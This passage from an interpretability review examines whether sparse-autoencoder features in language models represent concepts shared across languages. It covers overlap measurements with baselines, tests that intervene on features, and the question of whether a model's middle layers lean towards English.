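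A concept cell can fire when its concept is absent from the picture. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found that 33 of 61 concept neurons responded to other pictures only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's preferred concept. If features behave similarly, some apparent false alarms will be cases where the model is using a concept that the input doesn't mention.

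### Freiesleben's two conditions

These recordings show when a neuron fires, not what would happen without it. Researchers can intervene much more freely in an artificial network, and Freiesleben builds this into a definition. Part of a network represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part activates on instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions.

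A part can be a single variable or a combination of several, so a sparse autoencoder feature is a candidate. Ronge and colleagues adopted the definition as a working hypothesis for their coffee features.

Read literally, the coactivation condition covers only inputs that contain the concept, so even feature B, which fired on every input, meets it. Freiesleben holds elsewhere that having a concept includes being able to tell what it does not apply to, so also requiring the part to stay inactive on other inputs would fit the spirit of the definition. The table applies the conditions as written.

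| Rival explanation | Coactivation | Functional role | Do the conditions exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of triggers | Met for the forms on the list | Can be met | Only if the instances include new forms |
| Shared cue | Met where the cue is present | Can be met when the cue and the concept go together | Only if some instances lack the cue |
| Broader topic | Met | Met, though neighbouring concepts change too | No |
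| One language's word meaning | Met | Can be met | No |
| Autoencoder artefact | Can be met | Fails if the model does not use the direction | Partly, since a blend of two directions that the model does use can pass |

The conditions therefore need two additions to support a claim of abstraction. First, the instances must include unfamiliar forms and be paired with close non-instances. Second, interventions must have specific effects. For example, suppressing a volcano feature should impair answers about volcanoes in every language and leave answers about earthquakes largely intact. Even then, the tests cannot rule out that the feature represents a word meaning from one language unless they use concepts that languages divide differently.

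### Detecting, using and understanding

Claims about invariant features come in three strengths. The weakest is that the feature detects the concept, that is, it fires when the concept is present in the inputs tested and not otherwise. A stronger claim is that the model uses the feature as that concept. The strongest is that the model understands the concept.

If a direction tracks volcanoes across languages, it is reasonable to infer that the model uses it, because training adjusts the model to predict text better and the direction probably helps with that somewhere. But some information may be present only as a by-product. The late-layer language features that Qian and Scherrer studied show that a feature can clearly detect a language without measurably affecting the output.

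Freiesleben describes a similar gap in image classifiers. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane". Yet removing units that matched concepts lowered performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, with a 50% drop in one extreme case. Matching a concept is therefore poor evidence of how much a unit contributes. The network may still have used the removed units, since a loss can be small when other units carry the same information.

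Affecting the output isn't enough for use either. In Dretske's later theory, as the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises it, an internal indicator becomes a representation when it comes to control behaviour *because* of what it indicates. The "coff" feature doesn't meet this standard, because it affected the output only as a set of letters. To support the claim of use, an intervention on a feature should change the model's answers about what follows from the concept. Turning up a volcano feature ought to affect answers about ash, evacuations and cancelled flights, not just make the word "volcano" more likely. The intervention should also work at feature strengths that occur in ordinary text.

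The case for inferring understanding from such consequences is that understanding may consist entirely of them. Freiesleben treats having a concept as partly the ability to do things with it, and as something that comes in degrees. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, for example, has partly learned addition. On this view, a model that drew the right conclusions about volcanoes in every language and from pictures would understand volcanoes to a considerable extent, and a feature that contributed to all those conclusions would help explain that understanding.

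Freiesleben cites the philosopher Florian Boge, who argues that networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in certain contexts without capturing their meaning or their relations to other concepts. Wider testing could answer part of this objection, because relations between concepts can be tested through the inferences a model makes. But measuring a feature cannot settle whether meaning requires anything beyond those relations.

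Freiesleben's definition covers representation in the scientific sense, not understanding. The variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass in this sense, but nobody supposes that the equation understands mass. If a model understands a concept, that understanding belongs to the whole system, and the evidence for it has to come mainly from the range of things the model can do with the concept. A single invariant feature adds very little to that evidence.

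## Measuring how many features two languages share

A feature that fires on volcanoes in six languages may be typical of a model or rare. To estimate how many features two languages share overall, researchers run a text and its translation through the model, list the features active on each, and calculate what proportion appear on both lists. The answer depends on which texts they use, where in the model they look, what counts as active and, above all, what they compare the proportion with.

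### Setting up the comparison

The procedure starts with matched texts. An ordinary translation changes the language, the words and often the script, so a low score for shared features could come from any of these changes. Names and numerals that stay the same in translation can also raise the score. Serbian lets researchers change only the script, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed table converts one into the other without changing a word. Researchers can then change the wording or the language separately.

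The measured overlap can also depend on the layer. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and scored each feature by how evenly it fired across the languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers fired most evenly, while those in the early and late layers were more tied to one language. The pattern held both when English made up 90% of the training text and when there was no English, but it did not appear in a four-layer model.

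Middle layers still carry plenty of information about which language a sentence is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the vectors of each sentence's tokens and compared the result with the overall average for each language. In each of the first, middle and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

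Two translations can share most of their features even when the remaining features identify the language. If 50 of a sentence's 60 active features concern its content and ten mark its language, two translations can share 50 features out of 70, while the other ten in each still identify its language. A high overlap score in a middle layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer is language-neutral. The layer with the most overlap also varies between models. In Bogdanov and Huang (2026), *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, overlap in two Qwen models kept rising towards the last layers. Reporting every layer is safer than picking the one with the highest score.

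Each layer has a separate set of active features for every token, so researchers must also decide which tokens to use. Using only the last token gives one small set per text, and attention may have gathered information from the whole sentence there. But the last token is often a full stop, which may activate features for sentence endings regardless of what the sentence is about.

The alternative is to count a feature if it fires anywhere in the text. This catches a feature that fires only on the word "volcano", but it inflates the scores of long texts. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at random will fire somewhere in 18% of 20-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts, so two long texts will usually appear to share it.

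The activation threshold determines whether a feature counts as firing. With plain ReLU, researchers need to set a cutoff to exclude weak, less specific activations, whereas JumpReLU has a threshold built in. A Top-k dictionary can set a feature to zero just because other features were stronger.

### A worked example

The usual overlap score is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either:

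$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two versions of a sentence have 60 active features each and share 44. Together they have 60 + 60 − 44 = 76 distinct features, so the score is 44/76 = 0.58. If two unrelated sentences also have 60 active features each but share 26, they have 94 distinct features and score 26/94 = 0.28.

The second number, 0.28, is the baseline, and it is far above chance. If features fired at random from a dictionary of 65,536, two sets of 60 would usually share none. Unrelated sentences share 26 features because they are alike in other ways, such as language, grammar, length or final punctuation. The matched pair is alike in these ways too, so only the difference between 0.58 and 0.28 is evidence of shared meaning.

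The score is also easy to misread as the percentage of one sentence's active features that the other shares. If two sentences have the same number of active features, a score of 0.58 means that they share 73% of them. If one sentence has 60 active features and the other has 30, the score cannot exceed 0.50, even if all 30 are shared.

A baseline pair should resemble the matched pair in everything except meaning. For a Serbian sentence written in two scripts, the baseline should be two unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script. Using an unrelated English sentence would make the baseline too low, and the researcher would attribute overlap to shared meaning when it comes from the shared language. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, as in a study of slang covered later.

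### Serbian in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, applied this procedure to five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The study used 30 triplets, each containing a short sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Every sentence appeared in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Using public dictionaries with 65,536 features, Karne recorded the features active on the last token at three or four layers of each model.

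Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other scored 0.47, and unrelated sentences in different scripts scored 0.28. Unrelated Serbian and English sentences scored 0.19, so using them as the baseline would have exaggerated the effect of meaning by 0.09.

The averages hide a strong trend with model size. The table's last column gives the difference in feature overlap between the same sentence in two scripts and unrelated sentences in two scripts.

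| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence | Sentence and paraphrase | Unrelated sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Karne reasonably concludes that larger models represent meaning more independently of script, but more of the change comes from the falling baseline than from the rising score for matched sentences. In the smallest model, any two Serbian sentences activate similar features. The larger models are better both at distinguishing sentences and at matching the two scripts. Paraphrase scores barely change with model size, but their distance from the baseline grows from 0.07 to 0.26, again mostly because the baseline falls. Each model also has its own dictionary, which could account for part of the trend.

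The study's main finding, that changing a sentence's script alters the active features less than rewording it does, holds only for the three largest models. In the 1B model, the two changes have about the same effect. In the 270M model, rewording has the smaller effect. A paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.6, while the same sentence in the other script scored 0.50.

Thirty short, machine-translated sentences are a small sample, and reading features at the last token could let punctuation affect the scores. Karne describes the two scripts as having no tokens in common, but they use the same punctuation. The paper prints none of its test sentences, so readers cannot check whether they all end in the same mark. If they do, the shared mark raises matched and unrelated scores alike, and the difference between them is mostly unaffected. If some are questions, a sentence and its conversion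 would both end in a question mark while the unrelated sentence often would not, so punctuation would account for part of the difference. Pairing each sentence with an unrelated one that has the same final mark would prevent this.

Even without that problem, the cross-script score is weak evidence of abstract concepts. The conversion works letter by letter, so the model could be treating the two versions of each word as alternative spellings. The paraphrase comparison is a stricter test, though a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words. Karne did not intervene on the shared features, so the results do not show whether the model uses them.

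### A larger test with Russian and English

A follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), uses 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers checked the paraphrases, and the unrelated sentence paired with each original was within three words of its length. The scores below are measured at the last token, as before, and averaged over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

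| What changes | Example | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

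The last two rows are the most useful because they use the same pair of languages and differ mainly in whether the sentences mean the same thing. In one middle layer, a text had about 22 active features on average. If two texts each have that many, a score of 0.39 means they share about 12 features, and 0.13 means they share about five. The English–Russian score peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

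Karne also checked whether tokenisation could explain the cross-script scores. Serbian sentences take about 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 40 in Latin letters. The difference in token count accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

Two things besides sentence meaning could still contribute to the gap between 0.39 and 0.13. First, Karne asked for paraphrases that kept names, numbers and technical terms, which the unrelated sentences would rarely share. Second, the unrelated sentences were matched by length, language and script, but not by topic. A stricter baseline would pair a sentence about a skier with a different sentence about skiing.

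When Karne averaged over tokens instead of reading the last one, the conditions kept their order but no longer separated cleanly from their baselines. This is a practical reason to prefer the last token, but a researcher who picks the readout that gives the clearest result should confirm it on new sentences.

The first study's cutoff for counting a feature as active probably made no difference. Karne counted a feature as active if its activation exceeded 0.1, and described this value as the JumpReLU threshold. In the middle layer that the follow-up examined, however, the learned thresholds ranged from about 200 to 5,200. If the thresholds in the earlier dictionaries are similar, JumpReLU had already set to zero everything that a cutoff of 0.1 would remove. Few of the active features in the follow-up were borderline, and the median one fired at 1.67 times its threshold.

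An average overlap can also hide features that fail in one language or script. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. At layer 53, these features failed to fire 7% of the time on an English paraphrase, 26% of the time on the Serbian version in Latin script, and 35% of the time on the Serbian version in Cyrillic. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

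Choosing the features by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian, as Karne acknowledges. It does not explain the gap between the two Serbian versions, which have the same wording in different scripts. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Cyrillic Serbian, and adds that a more general feature may fire where the specific one does not. A good score for English and Russian therefore does not guarantee a good score for a less common language.

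### Paragraphs in English, French and Chinese

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) measured feature overlap between languages on whole paragraphs to test whether the shared features they had found in a circuit for antonyms were typical of the model. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Their dictionary of 30 million features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

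Claude translated paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, the researchers counted the features that fired somewhere in both versions and divided by the number that fired in either. For the baseline, they did the same with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, and overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Overlap was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs are more informative than English–French, because English and French share an alphabet and many spellings. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. However, as with Gemma, the two models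 have different dictionaries, and two models are not enough to establish a trend.

A feature counted if it fired anywhere in a paragraph, so the length of the text could have affected the measured overlap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that overlap does increase with length, and it considers two explanations. Longer texts might produce more accidental activations, or activate more features that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

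To separate them, the researchers compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, and then the last sentences. Later sentences are not longer on average, so accidental activations should affect both comparisons equally. Features overlapped more between the last sentences than between the first. For unrelated paragraphs, they overlapped less between the last sentences, which is hard to explain by features that respond only to position.

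This preliminary result is good evidence that context makes the features more specific to the content. But sentence length stayed roughly constant, so the test doesn't measure how much more accidental activations add to the score for a whole paragraph than for a short sentence. Unrelated texts should therefore be as long as the originals, and scores for paragraphs cannot be compared directly with scores for sentences.

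### What the shared features respond to

An overlap score doesn't show what the shared features respond to. Bogdanov and Huang examined some shared features in a study of mathematical reasoning. They had five models attempt school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, and trained Top-k autoencoders on the written reasoning, with 128 active features per token.

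The proportion of active features that two languages shared ranged from 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B to 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma shared about 90% of its features regardless of which problem it was solving, so the overlap provides almost no information about the problem and is not strong evidence of a common way of reasoning.

The 90% of features shared in Bogdanov and Huang's study corresponds to a Jaccard score of about 0.82, but the same model had a baseline of 0.25 in Karne's first study. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bogdanov and Huang's dictionaries came from a set of very similar texts. The percentage of shared features can therefore vary for the same model.

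For their audit, the researchers searched one layer in each of four models for features active in at least four of the six languages on the last token before the formatted answer. They ranked the features by how many problems activated them and how strongly, then found the words that activated each one most. Of the nine features they list, six respond to punctuation where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, such as the full stop after "23 jewels" and "23 bijoux". One responds to the word or punctuation mark that introduces the answer, which is "ist" in German, "es" in Spanish and a colon in Chinese. The other two mark the start of a reasoning step or a change of format. None of the nine represents a quantity, an operation or anything else specific to a particular problem.

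Bogdanov and Huang see these features as a real, interpretable structure that the languages share, and that seems right. Recognising that an answer is complete, in any language, is a modest kind of abstraction, but it does not show that the model represents the problem itself in the same way in each language. The audit was also likely to find such features because it examined the boundary between the reasoning and the answer. Features in the middle of the reasoning might relate more to the mathematics.

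Karne reads features at the last token of a sentence, which may favour features that respond to sentence endings. A baseline of unrelated sentences removes most of the effect of these features on the score, since those sentences have endings too. Researchers can also discard features that fire on most unrelated texts before interpreting the ones that two translations share. The rest are better candidates for shared concepts.

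### Features specific to one language

Some features fire almost entirely in one language and therefore lower the overlap between translations. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B, using texts in 15 languages. For each feature they measured $p_k$, the proportion of tokens in language $k$ on which it fires. They divided these rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculated the entropy of the result:

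$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Low entropy means a feature's activity is concentrated in few languages. A feature that fires on 40% of Turkish tokens, 5% of English ones and 5% of Japanese ones has normalised rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.64. A feature that fired equally often in all three languages would score 1.10, and one that fired only in Turkish would score 0.

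Entropy doesn't depend on how often a feature fires overall, so a feature that fired on a single Turkish word and nowhere else would also score 0. Andrylie and colleagues therefore required a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. They called it specific to that language if it fired less than half as often in every other language. The Turkish feature in the example would qualify if it fired in nearly every Turkish text.

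Out of about 2 million features, 540 met these conditions for a single language and another 503 met them for several. The method finds features that are active almost all the time in a language, which are more likely to concern its grammar and common words than particular concepts. A feature for volcanoes, for example, would fire on far fewer than 10% of tokens in ordinary text, so it could not appear in either group, however multilingual it was. The two counts therefore do not show whether language-specific features outnumber shared ones overall.

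Language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the finding that late layers depend more on the output language, but gives less support to the idea that early layers do too. Harrasse and colleagues counted a much wider range of features, which may explain the difference.

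The automatic labels came from each feature's strongest activations and probably miss what it does the rest of the time. Two of the Korean features, for example, are labelled as recognising passages about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But to pass the filter, a Korean feature must fire in almost every Korean example, and most of those have nothing to do with King Sejong. The researchers also describe a Japanese-specific feature that fires strongly on parts of Bulgarian words.

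Some evidence suggests that the model uses both the language-specific features and the shared ones. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features specific to one language, the model's text predictions became worse mainly in that language. Suppressing the features common to all 15 languages made its predictions worse in every one of them. These experiments changed many features at once, so they do not show what any single shared feature contributes.

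## Testing whether a shared feature does the same work in every language

Suppressing many shared features at once can show that a model uses at least some of them. But a single feature can fire on the same concept in English and Japanese and still affect the output only in English.

A model has the same weights in every language, so a feature that fires at a given strength always adds the same vector to the residual stream. How later layers respond depends on what else is in the stream. Suppose a volcano feature adds 2 to the input of a later ash feature, which fires only when its input exceeds 3. In an English sentence, other features add 2, so the total is 4 and the ash feature fires. In the Japanese translation, they add only 0.5, so the total is 2.5 and the ash feature stays off. The volcano feature fires equally in both sentences, but removing it changes whether the ash feature fires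 only in English. Attention can cause a similar difference if later tokens attend to the word "volcano" in one language and not in the other.

### How the intervention test works

Overlap scores record only which features fire, so they cannot show whether a shared feature has the same effect in every language. Researchers can test this by intervening on the feature. They take a feature that recurs in several languages, write down what changing it should do, and then change it in languages they did not use to find it. Amplifying the feature should strengthen the expected behaviour, and ablating it should weaken that behaviour. Researchers can also swap features, for example by suppressing one for volcanoes and adding one for hurricanes. The model's answers should then be about hurricanes, whatever the language of the prompt.

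A swap is the most demanding of these tests because it has to produce a particular new answer, which general damage to the model would be very unlikely to do. Ablation is the easiest to misread, since removing almost any strongly active feature can make the output worse, so it needs controls. The best controls are features that passed the same selection as the feature being tested. Random dictionary features are poor controls because most are inactive on any given input, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Researchers should also make the same change during an unrelated task, where it should have little effect.

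### The "opposite of small" circuit

The clearest swaps across languages come from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese. Each asked for the opposite of "small" and stopped just after an opening quotation mark, so the model's next token had to be the answer. The attribution graphs for the three prompts were very similar:

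1. On the word for "small", early features represent the idea of size.
2. On the last token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an antonym. By changing where attention looks, they lead the model from "small" to multilingual features that promote words for "large".
3. In parallel, features in the first few layers track the language, using cues such as the style of the quotation mark. They activate later features that promote the word for "large" in that language.

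The graphs describe a simplified copy of the model built from transcoder features, so they are hypotheses about the real model. To test them, the researchers sorted the features into groups by hand, fixed the labels, and then swapped one group at a time in the real model. For the first two swaps, they took the new features from an English prompt, even when adding them to a French or Chinese one.

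| What changes | Where | Features suppressed | Features added | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | last token, middle layers | antonym | synonym | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | the word for "small", early layers | size | heat, from the word "hot" | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | last token, first few layers | the prompt's language | another language | the same antonym in the other language |

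Each swap changed one part of the answer and preserved the other two. This is strong evidence that the groups have the same function in all three languages. If the synonym features worked only in English, adding them to the Chinese prompt should have produced an English word, nonsense or no change. The operation swap also weakened the "large" features downstream and left the features upstream unchanged, as expected from the graph.

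The swaps worked only when the researchers set the synonym features well above their natural range. The answer changed to a synonym at about four times the features' strength in the English synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. This crossover point was fairly consistent across the languages, which supports a shared mechanism. The extra strength may be needed because the features capture only part of the model's activity, and the rest still pushes the answer towards an antonym.

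The swaps also tested groups of features, not single ones. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those 20 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which leave out features that contribute little to the answer. The number that matter in all three languages may be higher, since a feature that falls just below the cutoff in one language counts as missing.

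The prompts are also simple, and Lindsey and colleagues chose a successful example to publish. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot trace how the antonym features redirect attention.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides a replication using individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the general structure does not depend on Anthropic's dictionary. It uses 54 antonym prompts, made from six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language. Tens of neurons encoded the word's meaning or the scale it belongs to, such as size or temperature. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons were only in the middle layers. The language neurons were spread throughout the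 model, with a large peak at the end.

### Translation features that recur but have little effect

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested single features with matched controls. Wu and colleagues had earlier found features in Gemma 2 that seemed to make the model start translating when asked. But every instruction and source text in their study was in English, so the features might have depended on English.

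Nguyen and colleagues searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, using public dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer. They ran the search in four settings: English to Chinese with instructions in English, Chinese to English with instructions in Chinese, Chinese to Japanese with instructions in English, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in Chinese. Only the last setting contained no English.

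In each setting, they looked for features that fired strongly and often at certain points in the prompt, such as the token just before the source text. They then ablated each candidate and kept it only if the ablation shifted the model's state in nearly the same direction every time. Between 42 and 206 features passed in each setting. In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings, and it is a coincidence that the number is the same across models.

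By most standards, these are good candidates for features that do the same work in every language. The researchers then doubled each feature or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, using 862 passages that they had not used in the search. They measured the results with COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling it should raise the score and setting it to zero should lower it.

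One feature in each model clearly did both. The table shows the change in COMET score relative to the unmodified models, which scored between 63 and 68 for Gemma 2 and between 75 and 78 for Gemma 3.

| Translation | Instructions | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, ablated | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | +2.33 | −0.49 | +1.45 | −3.49 |
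| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | +5.22 | −3.96 | +2.23 | −3.78 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.59 | −4.15 |

The researchers then tested these two features in 19 further settings, 13 of which involved Arabic, Russian or Vietnamese, languages that were not used in the search. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translation in all 23 settings, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and ablating it made translation worse in all of them, by 0.49 to 8.93 points. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature had less consistent effects, which ranged from −0.41 to +2.50 points, with a statistically significant gain in 19 settings. Ablating it lowered the score significantly in 22 settings, by up to 4.95 points. In the remaining setting, Arabic to English with Arabic instructions, neither change had a significant effect. Gemma 3 translates better to begin with, which may explain why doubling helped it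 less.

The two features seem to affect whether the model translates at all, rather than which words it chooses. Without intervention, Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese text for 35.6% of the English-to-Chinese passages. Doubling the feature reduced this to 21.9%, and ablating it increased it to 52.9%. In one example, the ablated model described an English news passage in English instead of translating it.

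Two checks support this reading. First, the effect did not depend on the exact strength. It usually peaked at two to three times the natural value, much closer to normal than the sixfold strength in the Haiku experiment. Second, doubling the Gemma 2 feature barely changed the model's scores on summarising texts and finding names in them. This second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was already very bad at both tasks. For example, its summaries in Arabic scored 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left almost no room for a decline.

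### What the other recurring features did

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only one recurring feature per model has a causal role that transfers, but the results in their tables seem more complicated, especially for Gemma 3. The ranges below cover the four settings used in the search.

| Model and feature | Change when doubled | Change when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 (the one they select) | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
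| Gemma 3, layer 18, no. 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, no. 2024 | −0.62 to −0.08 | +0.28 to +0.63 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |

The layer 18 feature improves translation when doubled and harms it when ablated in all four settings, as the hypothesis predicts. Five more of the Gemma 3 features do the same, again with smaller effects than the selected one. If the signs were random and independent, each feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight predictions, so we would expect no matches among the other 21. The signs are not fully independent, because the settings use the same passages, and the table gives no significance levels for these features. Even so, chance seems unlikely to explain six matches.

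In Gemma 3, seven features therefore transfer if only the signs of their effects count, but only one does if the effects must also be large. The conclusion is clearer in Gemma 2, where the selected feature is the only one with the right signs throughout.

The layer 12 feature in Gemma 3 fails the test for a different reason. Both changes make translation worse in every setting, and ablation makes it drastically worse. Translation in all four settings clearly depends on the feature being at roughly its natural strength. Its effect is at least as consistent as the translation switch's, though it isn't a translation switch itself. Testing only for the expected role can miss a feature that has the same unexpected role in every language.

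The layer 25 feature in Gemma 2 is the best example of a shared feature whose effect depends on the target language. It fires in all four settings, but ablating it lowers the score by 9 to 12 points when the model translates into Chinese or Japanese and raises the score by 3 points when the model translates into English. Doubling it hurts translation most when the target is English. These results are consistent with a feature that pushes the output away from English, but the study does not test that explanation.

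Like the layer 8 feature, most of the remaining features have effects that are well under a point or vary in sign. They may still contribute as a group, since the researchers changed only one at a time. To check that the search had not discarded another feature with a strong effect, they also doubled 20 Gemma 2 features that had passed in the English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four. The best of these improved translation by only 0.65 points.

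### Is the shared space neutral or English?

A feature that has the same effect in every language might still represent the English version of a concept. Some of the evidence for this comes from the logit lens. A language model normally converts only the vector from its final layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers to show which words they are closest to.

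In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which turns each layer's activations into next-token probabilities, on Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* ("flower") into 花. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent was noticeably probable. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The same happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, with no translation in the prompt. For German, French and Russian, the researchers excluded words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents, so shared spelling does not explain the result.

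Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that is partly separate from the words of any language but closer to English words than to others. The logit lens has to express every vector in words, so even a fairly neutral representation will appear as English if English words are nearest. English words in the lens's output therefore don't establish that the model translates its input into English, processes it there, and translates the result back.

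Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make a stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They studied whole sentences in four other models, checking whether the English equivalent of each word a model wrote appeared in the logit lens readings. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, whose training covered 23 languages. English equivalents appeared most often for nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama 3.1 70B, they rarely appeared for grammatical words such as articles.

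The researchers also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using directions computed from sentences in one language to influence text in another. Directions from English generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models choose words for these topics in English. Alternatively, the models may handle English better, so that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The fact that English directions work at all on Dutch or Mandarin text is evidence that these languages share directions with English.

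Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku works out the answer with features shared across languages, but that English is its default output. The multilingual features for "large" are connected more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relies more on additional features that promote the word in that language. The features for English quotation marks support the English answer indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have suppressed it.

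### Changing the training mixture

Nearly all existing models learned mostly from English, so comparing them cannot show whether English dominance causes the sharing. Harrasse and colleagues therefore trained their own 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained one further model on equal parts of those four languages, without English. They also built their tokenizers from evenly mixed text, so that differences in how words were split would not explain differences between the models.

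The overlap measurements showed that features in the middle layers fired most evenly across languages, with or without English. Attribution graphs for simple prompts, such as completing a list of the seasons, also contained multilingual groups of features in these layers. A shared space therefore doesn't need English, or any dominant language.

The mixture still affects how close the space is to English. The overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English text increased. Dominant languages also had fewer features that fire on most of their tokens, which fits the idea that a default language needs less marking. When the researchers replaced one language's late features with another's, words in the new language became much more likely, but a fully correct answer usually required further changes. These models have about 178 million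 parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Results from other models also indicate that the leaning follows the training data. Sonkin and Baeumel (2026), in *Separating Syntax from Language*, found English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B as they translated, but not in mGPT, a smaller model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. A model can also favour another language alongside English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model processed audio clips with English prompts, 52.6% of the leading words in its middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The input contained no Chinese, so this result is hard to explain as the model thinking in English.

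Learning a second language can also change how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models that also learned a second language. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as one from red to white. Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than two English-only models differed from each other. For instance, "wedding dress" might sit nearer to red or to white depending on the second language.

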